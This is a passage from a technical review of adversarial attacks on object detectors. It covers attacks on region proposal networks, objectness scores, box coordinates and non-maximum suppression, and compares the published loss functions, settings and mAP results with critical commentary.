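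By 2026, DAG had become a standard test for one-stage detectors. *LipSSD* ran it for 100 iterations with a limit on the total squared change, and it reduced an unprotected SSD from 78.7 to 0.0 mAP on VOC. None of the other five attacks in that comparison reduced it below 1 mAP. *LipSSD* reports no DAG result for its airport runway dataset, presumably because "runway" is the only object class, so DAG has no wrong object class to target.

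*Category-wise Attack* (2020) states that DAG cannot attack detectors without anchors, because it relies on the top proposals and these detectors have none. The paper instead attacks CenterNet, which outputs a heatmap for each class, with high values marking the positions of objects. It selects the important heatmap pixels for each class and attacks those, which in DAG's terms amounts to a new list of targets. The paper also criticises DAG for attacking one object at a time, although DAG's loss sums over every target in the image. A follow-up, *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023), offers two versions of the heatmap attack, one that changes few pixels and one that spreads faint noise over many. *LipSSD* later ran DAG on FCOS, another detector without anchors, and lowered its mAP from 78.7 to 37.3 on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. Changing the targets was evidently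 enough to make the attack work, although SSD's mAP fell further on the same images, from 79.8 to 20.9.

Transformer detectors such as DETR use object queries instead of anchors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) extended three classifier attacks, including FGSM, to DETR by targeting its class labels. Like DAG, these attacks leave the boxes out of the loss. The target list is much shorter than DAG's because training assigns one query to each object. This should make the attack easier, but a version of the moving-proposals problem may return, with another query detecting the object after the first one fails. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that most existing attacks were designed for convolutional detectors and transfer poorly to transformers. Its own attack targets the attention layers in the transformer's encoder, which processes the backbone's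 features, instead of the output scores.

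## Attacks on the region proposal network

The second stage of a two-stage detector classifies only the regions that the first stage proposes, so the detector misses any object that no proposal covers. In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) therefore attacked the region proposal network (RPN) instead of the final labels that DAG attacks. Their method, Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP), needs no incorrect target class because the RPN only separates objects from background. They expected it to work against any model built around an RPN, including instance segmentation models, which outline each object's pixels.

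It is hard to deprive the second stage of useful proposals. The RPN passes on its 300 or so top-ranked boxes however low their scores are, so halving every score would not change which boxes it passes on. Scrambling the ranking also does limited harm, as Ren and colleagues showed in a test with random proposals. The second stage can also correct a proposal that is slightly off. To hide an object, an attacker has to rank hundreds of background boxes above all of the object's boxes, or move the object's boxes too far for the second stage to correct.

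### The label loss and the shape loss

R-AP first selects the proposals to attack. Proposal $j$ is positive ($z_j = 1$) if its IoU with some true object is above 0.1 and its objectness score $s_j$ is above 0.4. Otherwise $z_j = 0$, and the attack ignores it. The label loss is

$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j$$

Minimising this sum lowers the scores of the positive proposals. The shape loss acts on the four offsets that the RPN predicts for each anchor:

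$$L_{\text{shape}} = \sum_j z_j \big[ (\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2 \big], \qquad \tau = 100{,}000$$

Ordinary offsets mostly have magnitudes below 1. A horizontal offset of 100,000 would put the box ten million pixels to the right of a 100-pixel anchor, so $\tau$ only sets the direction in which the offsets change, and they are not meant to reach it. Minimising the loss raises all four offsets, which moves the box right and down and makes it wider and taller.

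Each step follows the gradient of the two losses added together, rescaled to a fixed length:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\left(x_t - \frac{30}{\lVert g_t \rVert_2}\, g_t\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_x (L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{shape}})$$

Here $\lVert g_t \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $g_t$. The loop stops after 210 steps, when no positive proposals remain, or when image quality falls below a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. This ratio is $10 \log_{10}(255^2/\text{mean squared change})$, so the limit corresponds to a root mean square change of about 8.

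Every run in the paper ended at the 210-step limit, and the quality check could hardly have stopped one earlier at these settings. Over 210 steps of length 30, the total change has a length of at most 6,300. For a 1,000 × 600 photograph, which has 1.8 million pixel values, that is a root mean square change of at most 4.7, or a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least about 35 decibels.

Even with full knowledge of the RPN, R-AP always still had positive proposals when its last step began, meaning boxes on the objects that scored above 0.4. Presumably the attack left the second stage with proposals that overlapped the objects but fitted them badly, and with a feature map altered by the same noise.

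### Which loss does the work?

The published settings make the two losses very unequal. The RPN computes the score from a raw output $u_j$ through the sigmoid function, $s_j = 1/(1+e^{-u_j})$, and the gradients with respect to the RPN's outputs are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial u_j} = 1 - s_j < 0.6, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{shape}}}{\partial \Delta x_j} = 2(\Delta x_j - 100{,}000) \approx -200{,}000$$

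The selection rule counts only proposals that score above 0.4 as positive, so their label gradient is always below 0.6. The shape loss gradient for each of the four offsets is therefore at least 330,000 times as large as the label loss gradient for the score. For a confident proposal with a score of 0.9, the label gradient is only 0.1.

The attack changes the image using the gradient with respect to the pixels, which also depends on how sensitive each output is to them. Scores and offsets come from the same RPN features, each through one small layer, so their sensitivities are unlikely to differ greatly. Even if the raw score were 1,000 times as sensitive as the offsets, the label loss would supply well under 1% of that gradient. Rescaling the step to length 30 does not change this share, because it shrinks the contributions of the label and offset losses equally.

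Zhang and Wang describe R-AP as a hybrid of classification and localisation terms. The formula does contain both, but by this calculation the attack acts almost entirely on the boxes. Li and colleagues add the two losses without weights and do not report testing either one alone. Unless their code rescaled a term, which the paper does not mention, objectness scores matter mainly through the rule that selects positive proposals. Reducing the target $\tau$ from 100,000 to 1,000 would give practically the same attack, and $\tau$ would have to be around 0.3 to balance the two losses.

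Suppose an anchor exactly matches the dog's true box, which is 100 pixels square. If all four offsets rise from 0 to 0.5, the box moves 50 pixels right and 50 down, its sides grow to 165 pixels, and its IoU with the true box drops to 0.22. If the offsets reach 1.0, the sides grow to 272 pixels and the IoU falls to just under 0.1. The proposal then no longer counts as positive, so the attack stops targeting it, though the proposal's score may be as high as before.

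A later paper from the same group shows that moving boxes can be enough. Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, tested a score loss and a shape loss separately on the RPN of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN. Each one alone reduced the detector's mAP from 47 to 2. They had replaced the distant target, however, with a loss that shrinks as the offsets $\Delta_j$ move away from their true values $\bar\Delta_j$:

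$$L_s = \exp\Big(-\sum_j z_j \lVert \Delta_j - \bar\Delta_j \rVert^2\Big)$$

This reverses the imbalance. The gradient of $L_s$ contains the exponential as a factor, and if 100 boxes each have a squared error of 0.1, that factor is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The shape loss still works on its own because the optimiser divides each gradient by its size, but its gradient should vanish when it is added to the score loss. Consistent with this, the sum of the two losses always came within one point of the score loss alone across four RPNs and nine target detectors. The shape loss transferred better on its own. With noise from the VGG-16 RPN, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 58 to 22 under the shape loss and to 36 under either the score loss or the sum.

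However, Larsen (2022) reports in *A Survey on Attacks and Defenses Targeting Region Proposals in Object Detectors* that Wang and colleagues tried Faster R-CNN's training losses separately and had much less success with the RPN's box loss alone. But they raised the ordinary training loss, which pushes each box further in whichever direction it already errs and barely pushes an accurate box at all. The pushes on neighbouring boxes may then conflict, whereas R-AP pushes all the boxes the same way.

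### Results on COCO

In 2018, Li and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 COCO images. They computed noise using the RPNs of five Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones. They also tested the noise on R-FCN, whose RPN they had not used to compute it. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Noise computed on | VGG-16 | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
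| None | 59.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| Random noise | 58.7 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| VGG-16 | 5.1 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| MobileNet | 56.8 | 11.0 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.8 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 52.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 | 17.3 | 54.4 |
| All five, added and halved | 37.5 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 47.0 |

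The paper presents R-AP as a universal way to degrade proposal-based models without knowing their details. The method works on different RPNs, since each detector lost between 36 and 54 points to noise generated from its own RPN. But the same noise was much less effective on a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone, which lost between 2.4 and 12.3 points. Even between the closely related ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the loss was only about 10 points.

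These detectors' RPNs share a design, but each has its own weights and uses features from its own backbone. R-AP's gradient passes through both to reach the pixels, so noise made for one detector may depend on more than the shared design and may not work on the others.

Combining the five perturbations gives the strongest black-box attack, which leaves the target detector noticeably worse but still working. The combination lowered R-FCN's score by 13.1 points, compared with 8.1 for the most effective single perturbation. Extra noise probably explains little of this gain, because half the sum of five unrelated perturbations of equal size is only about 1.1 times as large as one of them. Two instance-segmentation models lost 15 and 17 points. The combination is weaker against the detectors it was made from, and the VGG-16 detector keeps 37.5 mAP instead of 5.1.

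These results are weak evidence that the boxes are damaged most. Under the combined noise, R-FCN's score at an IoU threshold of 0.7 fell from 50.0 to 35.9, a relative loss of 28%, compared with 22% at the looser threshold. Less accurate boxes would produce a larger loss at the stricter threshold, but other kinds of damage can too.

Chow and colleagues reran R-AP in 2020 on PASCAL VOC and confirmed the white-box result, with mAP falling from 67.37 to 4.78. They also tested R-AP and DAG on resized images, and R-AP's noise lost most of its effect. Computed at 600 × 600 pixels, it left Faster R-CNN at 56.96 mAP at 500 × 500 and 53.21 at 700 × 700, compared with about 68 on clean images. DAG's noise survived enlargement much better, leaving 30.96 mAP at 700 × 700 and 13.75 at 800 × 800, compared with 50.12 for R-AP at 800 × 800. A possible reason is that the RPN's anchors have fixed sizes in pixels,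 so an enlarged object may match anchors that R-AP did not attack, while the second stage, which DAG targets, pools proposals of any size to the same grid.

### One perturbation for every image

R-AP computes new noise for each image. Wu, Huang and Gao (2019), in *G-UAP*, looked for a single perturbation that works on any image, which is the more common meaning of "universal" in this literature. An attacker can compute this perturbation in advance and add it to each new image with almost no further computation.

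For every box, the RPN outputs a probability of foreground and one of background. G-UAP seeks one perturbation $\delta$ that drives the first towards 0 and the second towards 1 on all images $x_i$ in a training batch. According to Larsen, it relies on a linear approximation,

$$p(x_i + \delta) \approx p(x_i) + J(x_i)\,\delta$$

where $J$ holds the gradients of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes the procedure as attacking each image in the batch and then merging the results. Unlike DAG, G-UAP does not assign a wrong class to each proposal, and it does not need to know how many objects an image contains.

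According to Larsen's rounded figures, G-UAP reduced the mAP of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN trained on VOC 2007 from 71 to 31, and that of a ResNet-101 version from 76 to 50. R-AP, which fits its noise to each image, does far more damage. Part of the gap may come from G-UAP's goal of lowering the RPN's scores, since the RPN passes on its 300 highest-scoring boxes even if every score is near zero.

G-UAP's transfer to other detectors partly makes up for its lower strength. Noise from the ResNet-101 detector lowered R-FCN's score from 74 to 45, a bigger drop than on the detector it came from. Noise from detectors trained on the larger VOC set worked slightly better against the VOC 2007 detectors than those detectors' own noise, lowering the score to 28 instead of 31 with VGG-16 and to 47 instead of 50 with ResNet-101. A pattern that has to work on many images probably cannot depend on the quirks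 of one set of weights. On SSD, which has no RPN, the VGG-16 noise lowered the score by only 10 points, from 78 to 68.

### Attacking both stages

Later attacks on Faster R-CNN rarely rely on the RPN alone. The second stage can also reject a box as background, so *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) uses both the RPN's objectness loss and the second stage's class loss to make objects vanish. It uses only the class loss to mislabel objects. Its version for Cascade R-CNN, which has several successive refinement steps, has to attack one objectness loss and three class losses. Larsen describes a camouflage pattern for physical objects that first reduces the number of valid proposals and then attacks the second stage's labels and boxes.

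*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) optimises the outline of a shape to fool infrared detectors. Its loss for Faster R-CNN suppresses the outputs of the region proposal network and the second stage at once. Average precision collapsed for Faster R-CNN and the one-stage RetinaNet, but fell only modestly for YOLOv3 and YOLOv8.

### Inside an attacked Faster R-CNN

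An attack on the detector's final outputs can also disturb the RPN. *DetectorDetective*, by Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, describes a tool that shows what each part of Faster R-CNN computes for a clean image and for the same image after a PGD attack. Their detector makes proposals from five feature maps, from P2 (the finest) to P6 (the coarsest). For each map, the tool shows where the RPN finds objects and how it adjusts the anchors.

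In one of three worked examples, a picture of a kite, the attacked detector reported several objects in empty sky. The clean P2 features were active only on the kite, while the attacked features were active at scattered points across the sky, and the RPN's objectness map showed the same pattern. Here the first stage proposed too many regions, the opposite of what R-AP is designed to do.

An attack on an image of a train moved the predicted box but left the label correct. The P2 features looked much the same before and after the attack. The clearest difference was in the RPN's offsets at P6, which formed a horizontal band along the train in the clean image and a tilted band in the attacked one. R-AP's shape loss is designed to cause this kind of error.

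In the last picture, the attacked detector labelled a bear as a dog. At P6, objectness hardly changed, and the RPN still found one large object in the middle. At P2, the RPN responded less to the lower half of the bear's face, including the nose.

Three hand-picked images cannot show how often each pattern occurs. But in the kite picture, the features were already wrong before the RPN used them, which suggests that an attack could target those features directly.

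### Attacking the features under the RPN

TransRPN, the 2021 method from the group behind R-AP, does this. It ignores scores and offsets and tries to make the network's internal features for the attacked image, $f'_i$, point in a different direction from those for the clean image, $f_i$:

$$L_f = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f_i^{\mathsf T} f'_i}{\lVert f_i \rVert \, \lVert f'_i \rVert}$$

Each term is the cosine similarity of two feature maps, which is 1 when they match up to scale, and the attack minimises the average over $k = 3$ maps. It takes up to 20 steps of size 1 with a budget of 15, adding half of the accumulated earlier gradient to each new one so that the direction stays steady. (For an unchanged image the similarity is already at its maximum and the gradient is zero. The published algorithm starts there, so presumably rounding errors supply the first direction.)

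The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 COCO images with noise computed on the VGG-16 RPN. It includes the separate losses for comparison.

| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47 | 58 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Random noise | 45 | 55 | 39 | 41 | 38 |
| Scores | 2 | 36 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
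| Shapes | 2 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 27 |
| Features (TransRPN) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

All three losses work on the detector used to generate the noise. On other detectors, the feature loss works much better than the other two, and its noise transfers from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 with almost no drop in effectiveness, which neither DAG nor R-AP came close to achieving. The noise budget is large, but random noise of the same size lowered scores by at most three points. Noise from the ResNet RPNs transferred less well, leaving the VGG-16 version of SSD at 20 or 21. Li and colleagues suspect that the more complex ResNet architecture makes the gradients less general.

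TransRPN also reduced the score of YOLACT, an instance-segmentation model with no RPN, from 49 to 7. However, it was less effective than UEA, the noise-generating network from Wei and colleagues, against SSD on VOC images of 300 × 300 pixels. SSD scored 26 mAP under TransRPN and 20 under UEA.

### Is a one-stage detector an RPN?

The paper attributes this transfer to the RPN being a "common bottleneck" of object detectors. Faster R-CNN contains an RPN, and SSD and YOLO resemble one. This is fair as a description of the designs, since an RPN and SSD both score and adjust anchors in a single pass. One could build a crude one-stage detector by adding class outputs to an RPN and dropping the second stage.

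The paper's own results count against this explanation of the transfer. An RPN resembles SSD and YOLO in how it turns features into scores and offsets, but attacks on those outputs transferred worst. The score loss on the VGG-16 RPN cut an SSD with the same backbone by 7 points and YOLOv3 by 6. When computed on any of the three ResNet RPNs, it left that SSD at 38 or 39, making it no more effective than random noise. Li and colleagues suggest that the score and shape losses overfit to the RPN's architecture.

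The feature maps that TransRPN attacks are not specific to the RPN either. For VGG-16, they are the outputs of the backbone layers Conv3-3, Conv4-3 and Conv5-3. The RPN's own layers come after these, and the feature loss doesn't use them, so TransRPN would compute the same noise on a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN with the RPN removed.

The RPN could still matter indirectly, because training it shapes the backbone's features. The paper's one relevant comparison is with DR, an earlier attack that disturbs the features of an ordinary image classifier, which has never had an RPN. On images of 224 × 224 pixels, DR lowered the VGG-16 version of SSD from 23 to 8 and YOLOv3 from 18 to 6, while TransRPN lowered them to 4 and 3. Most of the damage to one-stage detectors was therefore possible without an RPN. The difference was larger on the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN, where DR left 12 and TransRPN left 0. Since the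 two attacks use different losses and different numbers of steps, TransRPN's remaining advantage may not come from the RPN. Running TransRPN's loss on the backbone of an SSD, and again on a plain VGG-16 classifier, would help show whether it does, but the paper reports neither test.

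## Attacks on objectness, box coordinates and duplicate removal

DAG and R-AP each use a purpose-built loss, DAG's for class scores and R-AP's for an RPN. An attacker can instead use the detector's training loss, which already measures errors in its boxes, labels and objectness scores. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", bases a family of attacks on this idea. The attacker writes a list of objects $O^*$, which may be false, and changes the image to lower or raise the training loss on that list.

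### One update rule, four attacks

TOG starts from the clean image and repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L^*(x_t, O^*))\big)$$

This is PGD with a minus sign, so it lowers $L^*$. To raise a loss, an attacker sets $L^*$ to the negative of that loss. Chow and colleagues used ten steps of about 2 with a budget of about 8.

In their later comparison of attacks, Chow and colleagues defined four versions, which differ in the list, the loss terms and the direction.

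| Attack | Objects on the list | Loss terms | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | The true objects | All | Up |
| Vanishing | None | Objectness | Down |
| Fabrication | None | Objectness | Up |
| Mislabelling | The detected objects, with false labels | All | Down |

The original paper defines the vanishing attack with the full loss instead of objectness alone. For YOLOv3, both definitions give the same attack. The localisation and classification terms of its loss cover only boxes that match an object on the list, so both terms are zero when the list is empty.

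The two papers define fabrication differently. In the original paper, fabrication raises the full loss on the objects that the detector found in the clean image, which is nearly the same as the attack that the later paper calls "untargeted". This attack often fabricates objects because most candidate boxes cover background, and the easiest way to raise their loss is to raise their objectness. In four example pictures from the later paper, the untargeted attack made Faster R-CNN report false objects in three and miss both cats in the fourth.

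### TOG's vanishing loss and R-AP's label loss

With an empty list, the right answer for every box is "no object". TOG's vanishing loss and R-AP's label loss are then

$$L_{\text{TOG}} = -\sum_i \log(1-\hat o_i), \qquad L_{\text{R-AP}} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j$$

where $\hat o_i$ and $s_j$ are objectness scores and $z_j$ marks the proposals that R-AP attacks. Minimising either one lowers the scores. TOG lowers the penalty for the false answer "no object", while R-AP raises the penalty for the true answer "object". In terms of a box's raw output $u$, before the sigmoid, the gradients are

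$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{TOG}}}{\partial u_i} = \hat o_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{R-AP}}}{\partial u_j} = 1 - s_j$$

Both weights are positive, so the two losses change the image in the same direction when there is a single box, but they weight multiple boxes differently. If two boxes on a dog score 0.95 and 0.5, TOG gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.5, while R-AP gives them 0.05 and 0.5. TOG therefore puts more weight on the box that the user would see, while R-AP puts more on the one that is already doubtful.

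TOG also sums its loss over every box in the image, whereas R-AP drops a proposal once its score falls to 0.4. TOG has no equivalent of the shape loss that dominates R-AP. A low enough score removes a box from YOLOv3's output, but not necessarily from the RPN's list of proposals.

Chow and colleagues write out the loss terms only for YOLOv3. SSD has no objectness output, so the attack on it presumably uses the background class. The attack on Faster R-CNN probably also includes the second stage's background class.

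### Results on three families of detector

The table shows the mAP values reported by Chow and colleagues. The detectors were trained on VOC, except in the last row. The mislabelling attacks target either the most likely wrong class or the least likely class.

| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, likeliest | Mislabelling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
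| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD, 300 × 300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD, 512 × 512 | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (COCO) | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

All four attacks work on both one-stage and two-stage detectors. The weakest results on VOC are for vanishing on SSD, which fits the argument that redundant boxes make an object harder to hide. mAP falls towards zero in every column, so it is a poor measure of whether each attack had its intended effect. Detection counts are more informative. Vanishing sharply reduced the number of detected objects at every confidence cut-off, fabrication raised it, and mislabelling left it almost unchanged. When mislabelling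 targeted the least likely class, nearly all objects got a wrong label, but fewer than 80% got the chosen one.

TOG is faster than the earlier attacks R-AP and DAG but changes the image more. On Faster R-CNN, attack and detection together took 1.7 seconds per image with TOG, 4.0 with R-AP and 8.0 with DAG. TOG changed about 98% of pixels because it uses only the sign of the gradient, while R-AP and DAG changed about half. On a similarity index where 1 means identical images, TOG scored 0.86 and the other two scored 0.99 or higher.

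Chow and colleagues also trained a universal version of the vanishing attack on 12,800 images. Training took eight hours for the MobileNet YOLOv3, and adding the noise to a new image then took about a thousandth of a second. The noise left the two VOC versions of YOLOv3 at 14 and 20 mAP and the two SSDs at 32 and 46, so the gap between the two families is much wider when the same noise has to work on every image.

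### Shrinking boxes until they all survive

TOG's fabrication attack raises scores, but NMS still deletes fabricated boxes that overlap too much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, attacked NMS itself by making the boxes too small to overlap. For the boxes whose top class the attacker has chosen to attack, Daedalus minimises the average of

$$\big(\hat o_i \max_c \hat p_i(c) - 1\big)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2$$

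The first term pushes each box's score towards 1. The second shrinks its area $w_i h_i$ as a share of the image's area $WH$.

Take the two candidates from the earlier NMS example. Both are 100 pixels square, and their centres are 20 pixels apart. If each shrinks around its own centre to a side of $s$ pixels, with $s$ at least 20, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{s-20}{s+20}$$

| Side of each box | IoU of the two boxes | What NMS keeps at a limit of 0.45 |
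|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | One box |
| 60 | 0.50 | One box |
| 50 | 0.43 | Both boxes |
| 20 | 0 | Both boxes |

Halving each box's sides is enough, which takes a change of −0.69 in its width and height offsets. The better box then covers only a quarter of the dog's true box, so neither detection is correct at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. The attack adds a false detection and loses the true one, so mAP can fall to zero even though the detector still places boxes on the dog.

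Wang and colleagues also tried two losses that were more direct, one that penalised the IoU of every pair of boxes and one that shrank the boxes and pushed their centres apart. For an input of 416 × 416 pixels, YOLOv3 outputs 10,647 boxes, which form about 57 million pairs. The pairwise IoU loss took 2,376 seconds per image, while the simple loss above, the fastest of the three, took 1,337 seconds (about 22 minutes). When each attack aimed to cut its own loss by 70%, the simple loss succeeded on seven of ten images and the pairwise IoU loss on two. This comparison is loose, because a 70% cut in one loss may do more damage than a 70% cut in another.

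YOLOv3 produced 812 boxes on 100 clean COCO images and 286,469, or nearly 2,900 per image, on the attacked versions. At least 90% of the detections were false at the weakest attack setting, and up to 99.9% were false at stronger ones. The mAP on clean images was between 45 and 59, depending on the NMS threshold. The attack lowered it to at most 17.8, and to zero when the attack had to cut its loss by more than 20%. The average size of the noise grew about forty-fold between the 50% and 90% settings by Wang and colleagues' own measure, although they call the noise imperceptible.

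Changing the duplicate-removal rule did not help much. Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, but boxes that don't overlap keep their scores, and in most tests every detection was false. Wang and colleagues then tried discarding boxes smaller than about 4,200 (presumably square pixels, or a square 65 pixels wide). This barely changed the results, and it would also remove many real objects. They also printed the pattern as a poster, and the largest version worked 0.2 to 1.8 metres from the camera in an indoor scene.

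### Flooding NMS to slow the detector

NMS also takes longer when it receives more boxes. YOLO's network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image of a given size, so NMS is the part whose running time depends most on the image. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) used this to slow detection in *Phantom Sponges*. They had first tried to slow the network itself by activating more of its neurons, as earlier "sponge" attacks did, but for most images nearly all of YOLO's activations were already non-zero.

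If no two boxes overlap enough for NMS to delete one, each round removes only the box it keeps. For $n$ candidates, the number of comparisons is then

$$(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The worst-case number of comparisons in NMS grows quadratically with the number of candidates, not factorially as Shapira and colleagues state. If it grew factorially, NMS would never finish on the 80 or so candidates in a clean driving image. Going from 80 candidates to 19,200 raises the worst-case number of comparisons from 3,160 to about 184 million.

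The attack computes one universal perturbation from a loss with three parts:

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{count}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}} + (1-\lambda_1) L_{\text{keep}}$$

The first part raises the scores of boxes below the confidence cut-off and stops once they reach it, because a higher score would not add more work. The second shrinks boxes, as in Daedalus. The third rewards preserving the detections from the clean image, which makes the attack harder to notice. Shapira and colleagues directed the fabricated boxes to one class, "car", because NMS that runs separately for each class would otherwise split the boxes into smaller lists.

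The table gives results for a small version of YOLOv5 on driving images.

| Perturbation | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Preserves detections ($\lambda_1 = 0.6$) | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Ignores them ($\lambda_1 = 1$) | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The last row also had a larger noise budget. NMS time grew about 17-fold for 240 times as many candidates, far less than the quadratic formula suggests, probably because a graphics processor makes many comparisons at once. On video, the strongest setting increased processing time from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds per frame, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. Shapira and colleagues call this a 251% increase, but it is a 152% increase, to about 2.5 times the original time. That setting also lost most of the original objects, while the setting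 that kept 77% of them increased total time by only 45%, so a larger slowdown makes the attack easier to notice.

The preserving version puts its phantom boxes near the edges of the image, where driving scenes contain few objects. On VOC, whose images have no common layout, it produced only 3,000 candidates. A system can cap the number of boxes it passes to NMS, but phantom boxes may then crowd out real ones.

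Later studies disagree about how much these delays matter. According to *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), an attack called SlowTrack raised the crash rate of camera-based driving systems to 95%. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a much broader test, EVADE, which applied Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and two related attacks to 15 YOLO models on seven hardware platforms. Its results were mixed but strongly suggested that the attacks have little practical impact. Shapira and colleagues took their timings on one GPU and one CPU, so EVADE is better evidence about detectors in general, but delays could still harm a driving system that already has little processing time to spare.

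### Letting a bad box delete a good one

An attacker can also use NMS to move a box without changing any coordinates. ShiftAttack raises the score of a badly placed candidate until it outranks the good one, so NMS keeps the bad box and deletes the good one. Winter and colleagues classify this attack separately because it only shifts the predicted boxes.

In the dog example, the best candidate runs from 310 to 410 pixels and scores 0.90, and the true box runs from 300 to 400. Suppose a third candidate runs from 335 to 435 and scores 0.70. Its IoU with the best candidate is 0.60, so raising its score to 0.91 is enough to make duplicate removal delete the best candidate. The user still sees one dog, but the box is 35 pixels too far right. Its IoU with the true box is 0.48, just below VOC's threshold of 0.5, so it counts as an error.

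NMS also limits how far the bad box can be shifted. To delete the best candidate, the bad box must overlap it with an IoU above 0.45, so it can start no further right than 347 pixels, where its IoU with the true box is 0.36. A box further right would appear as a second dog, and the original detection would remain.

### NumbOD: the boxes and labels that come out

Attacks on an RPN or on NMS depend on a component that some detectors lack. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li et al., AAAI 2025) uses only the final boxes and class scores. For each true object, it selects the $k$ boxes with the highest IoU with the object, whatever their labels, and the $k$ best-placed boxes among those with the right label. The attack therefore ignores thousands of background boxes, but it needs the true objects to select boxes and the model's weights to compute gradients.

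For the first set, the attack uses the smooth L1 loss to pull both the top-left and bottom-right corners of each box towards (0, 0). This moves the box to the corner of the image and shrinks it. Unlike R-AP's shape loss, this loss has a bounded gradient, so it is less likely to outweigh the other terms.

For the second set, the attack lowers the probability of the true class and raises that of background:

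$$L_{\text{cls}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\log \hat p_n(\text{true}) - \log \hat p_n(\text{background})\big]$$

With softmax probabilities, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the raw scores, so this term is DAG's loss with background as the wrong class, averaged instead of summed. Choosing only boxes with the right label also resembles DAG's list of active targets. Detectors with independent yes-or-no outputs, such as YOLOv5, have no background class, so they presumably need another form of the term.

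NumbOD adds a loss on the image, using a wavelet transform to separate coarse shapes from fine texture. This loss rewards changes to the texture and penalises changes to the shapes. Removing any one of the four loss terms (boxes, labels, shapes or texture) weakened the attack.

Zhou and colleagues compared NumbOD with six earlier attacks. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, LGP, which was also meant to work on detectors of different designs. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. VFNet is a one-stage detector.

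| Attack | Faster R-CNN, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | VFNet, COCO | VFNet, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.98 | 74.45 | 51.31 | 73.95 |
| FGSM | 17.81 | 33.15 | – | – |
| PGD | 3.96 | 7.46 | – | – |
| DAG | 3.36 | 5.44 | – | – |
| R-AP | 11.30 | 47.46 | – | – |
| TOG | 8.90 | 5.25 | 12.85 | 10.41 |
| LGP | 1.49 | 3.41 | 13.49 | 10.99 |
| NumbOD | 0.38 | 0.54 | 5.49 | 1.96 |

NumbOD did the most damage in every column. Its margin on Faster R-CNN matters little in practice, since a detector at 3 mAP is already useless. Its margin on VFNet is larger, but the comparison there includes only two other attacks. Zhou and colleagues left out PGD and DAG because, in their view, these attacks cannot target one-stage detectors directly, although Zhang and Wang had already used DAG to do so.

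The scores for the older attacks also depend heavily on the set-up. R-AP left Faster R-CNN at 47.46 on VOC here, but at 4.78 in tests by Chow and colleagues, who used a VGG-16 backbone instead of ResNet-50. NumbOD ran for 50 rounds and TOG normally takes ten steps, so some of NumbOD's lead may come from extra computation.

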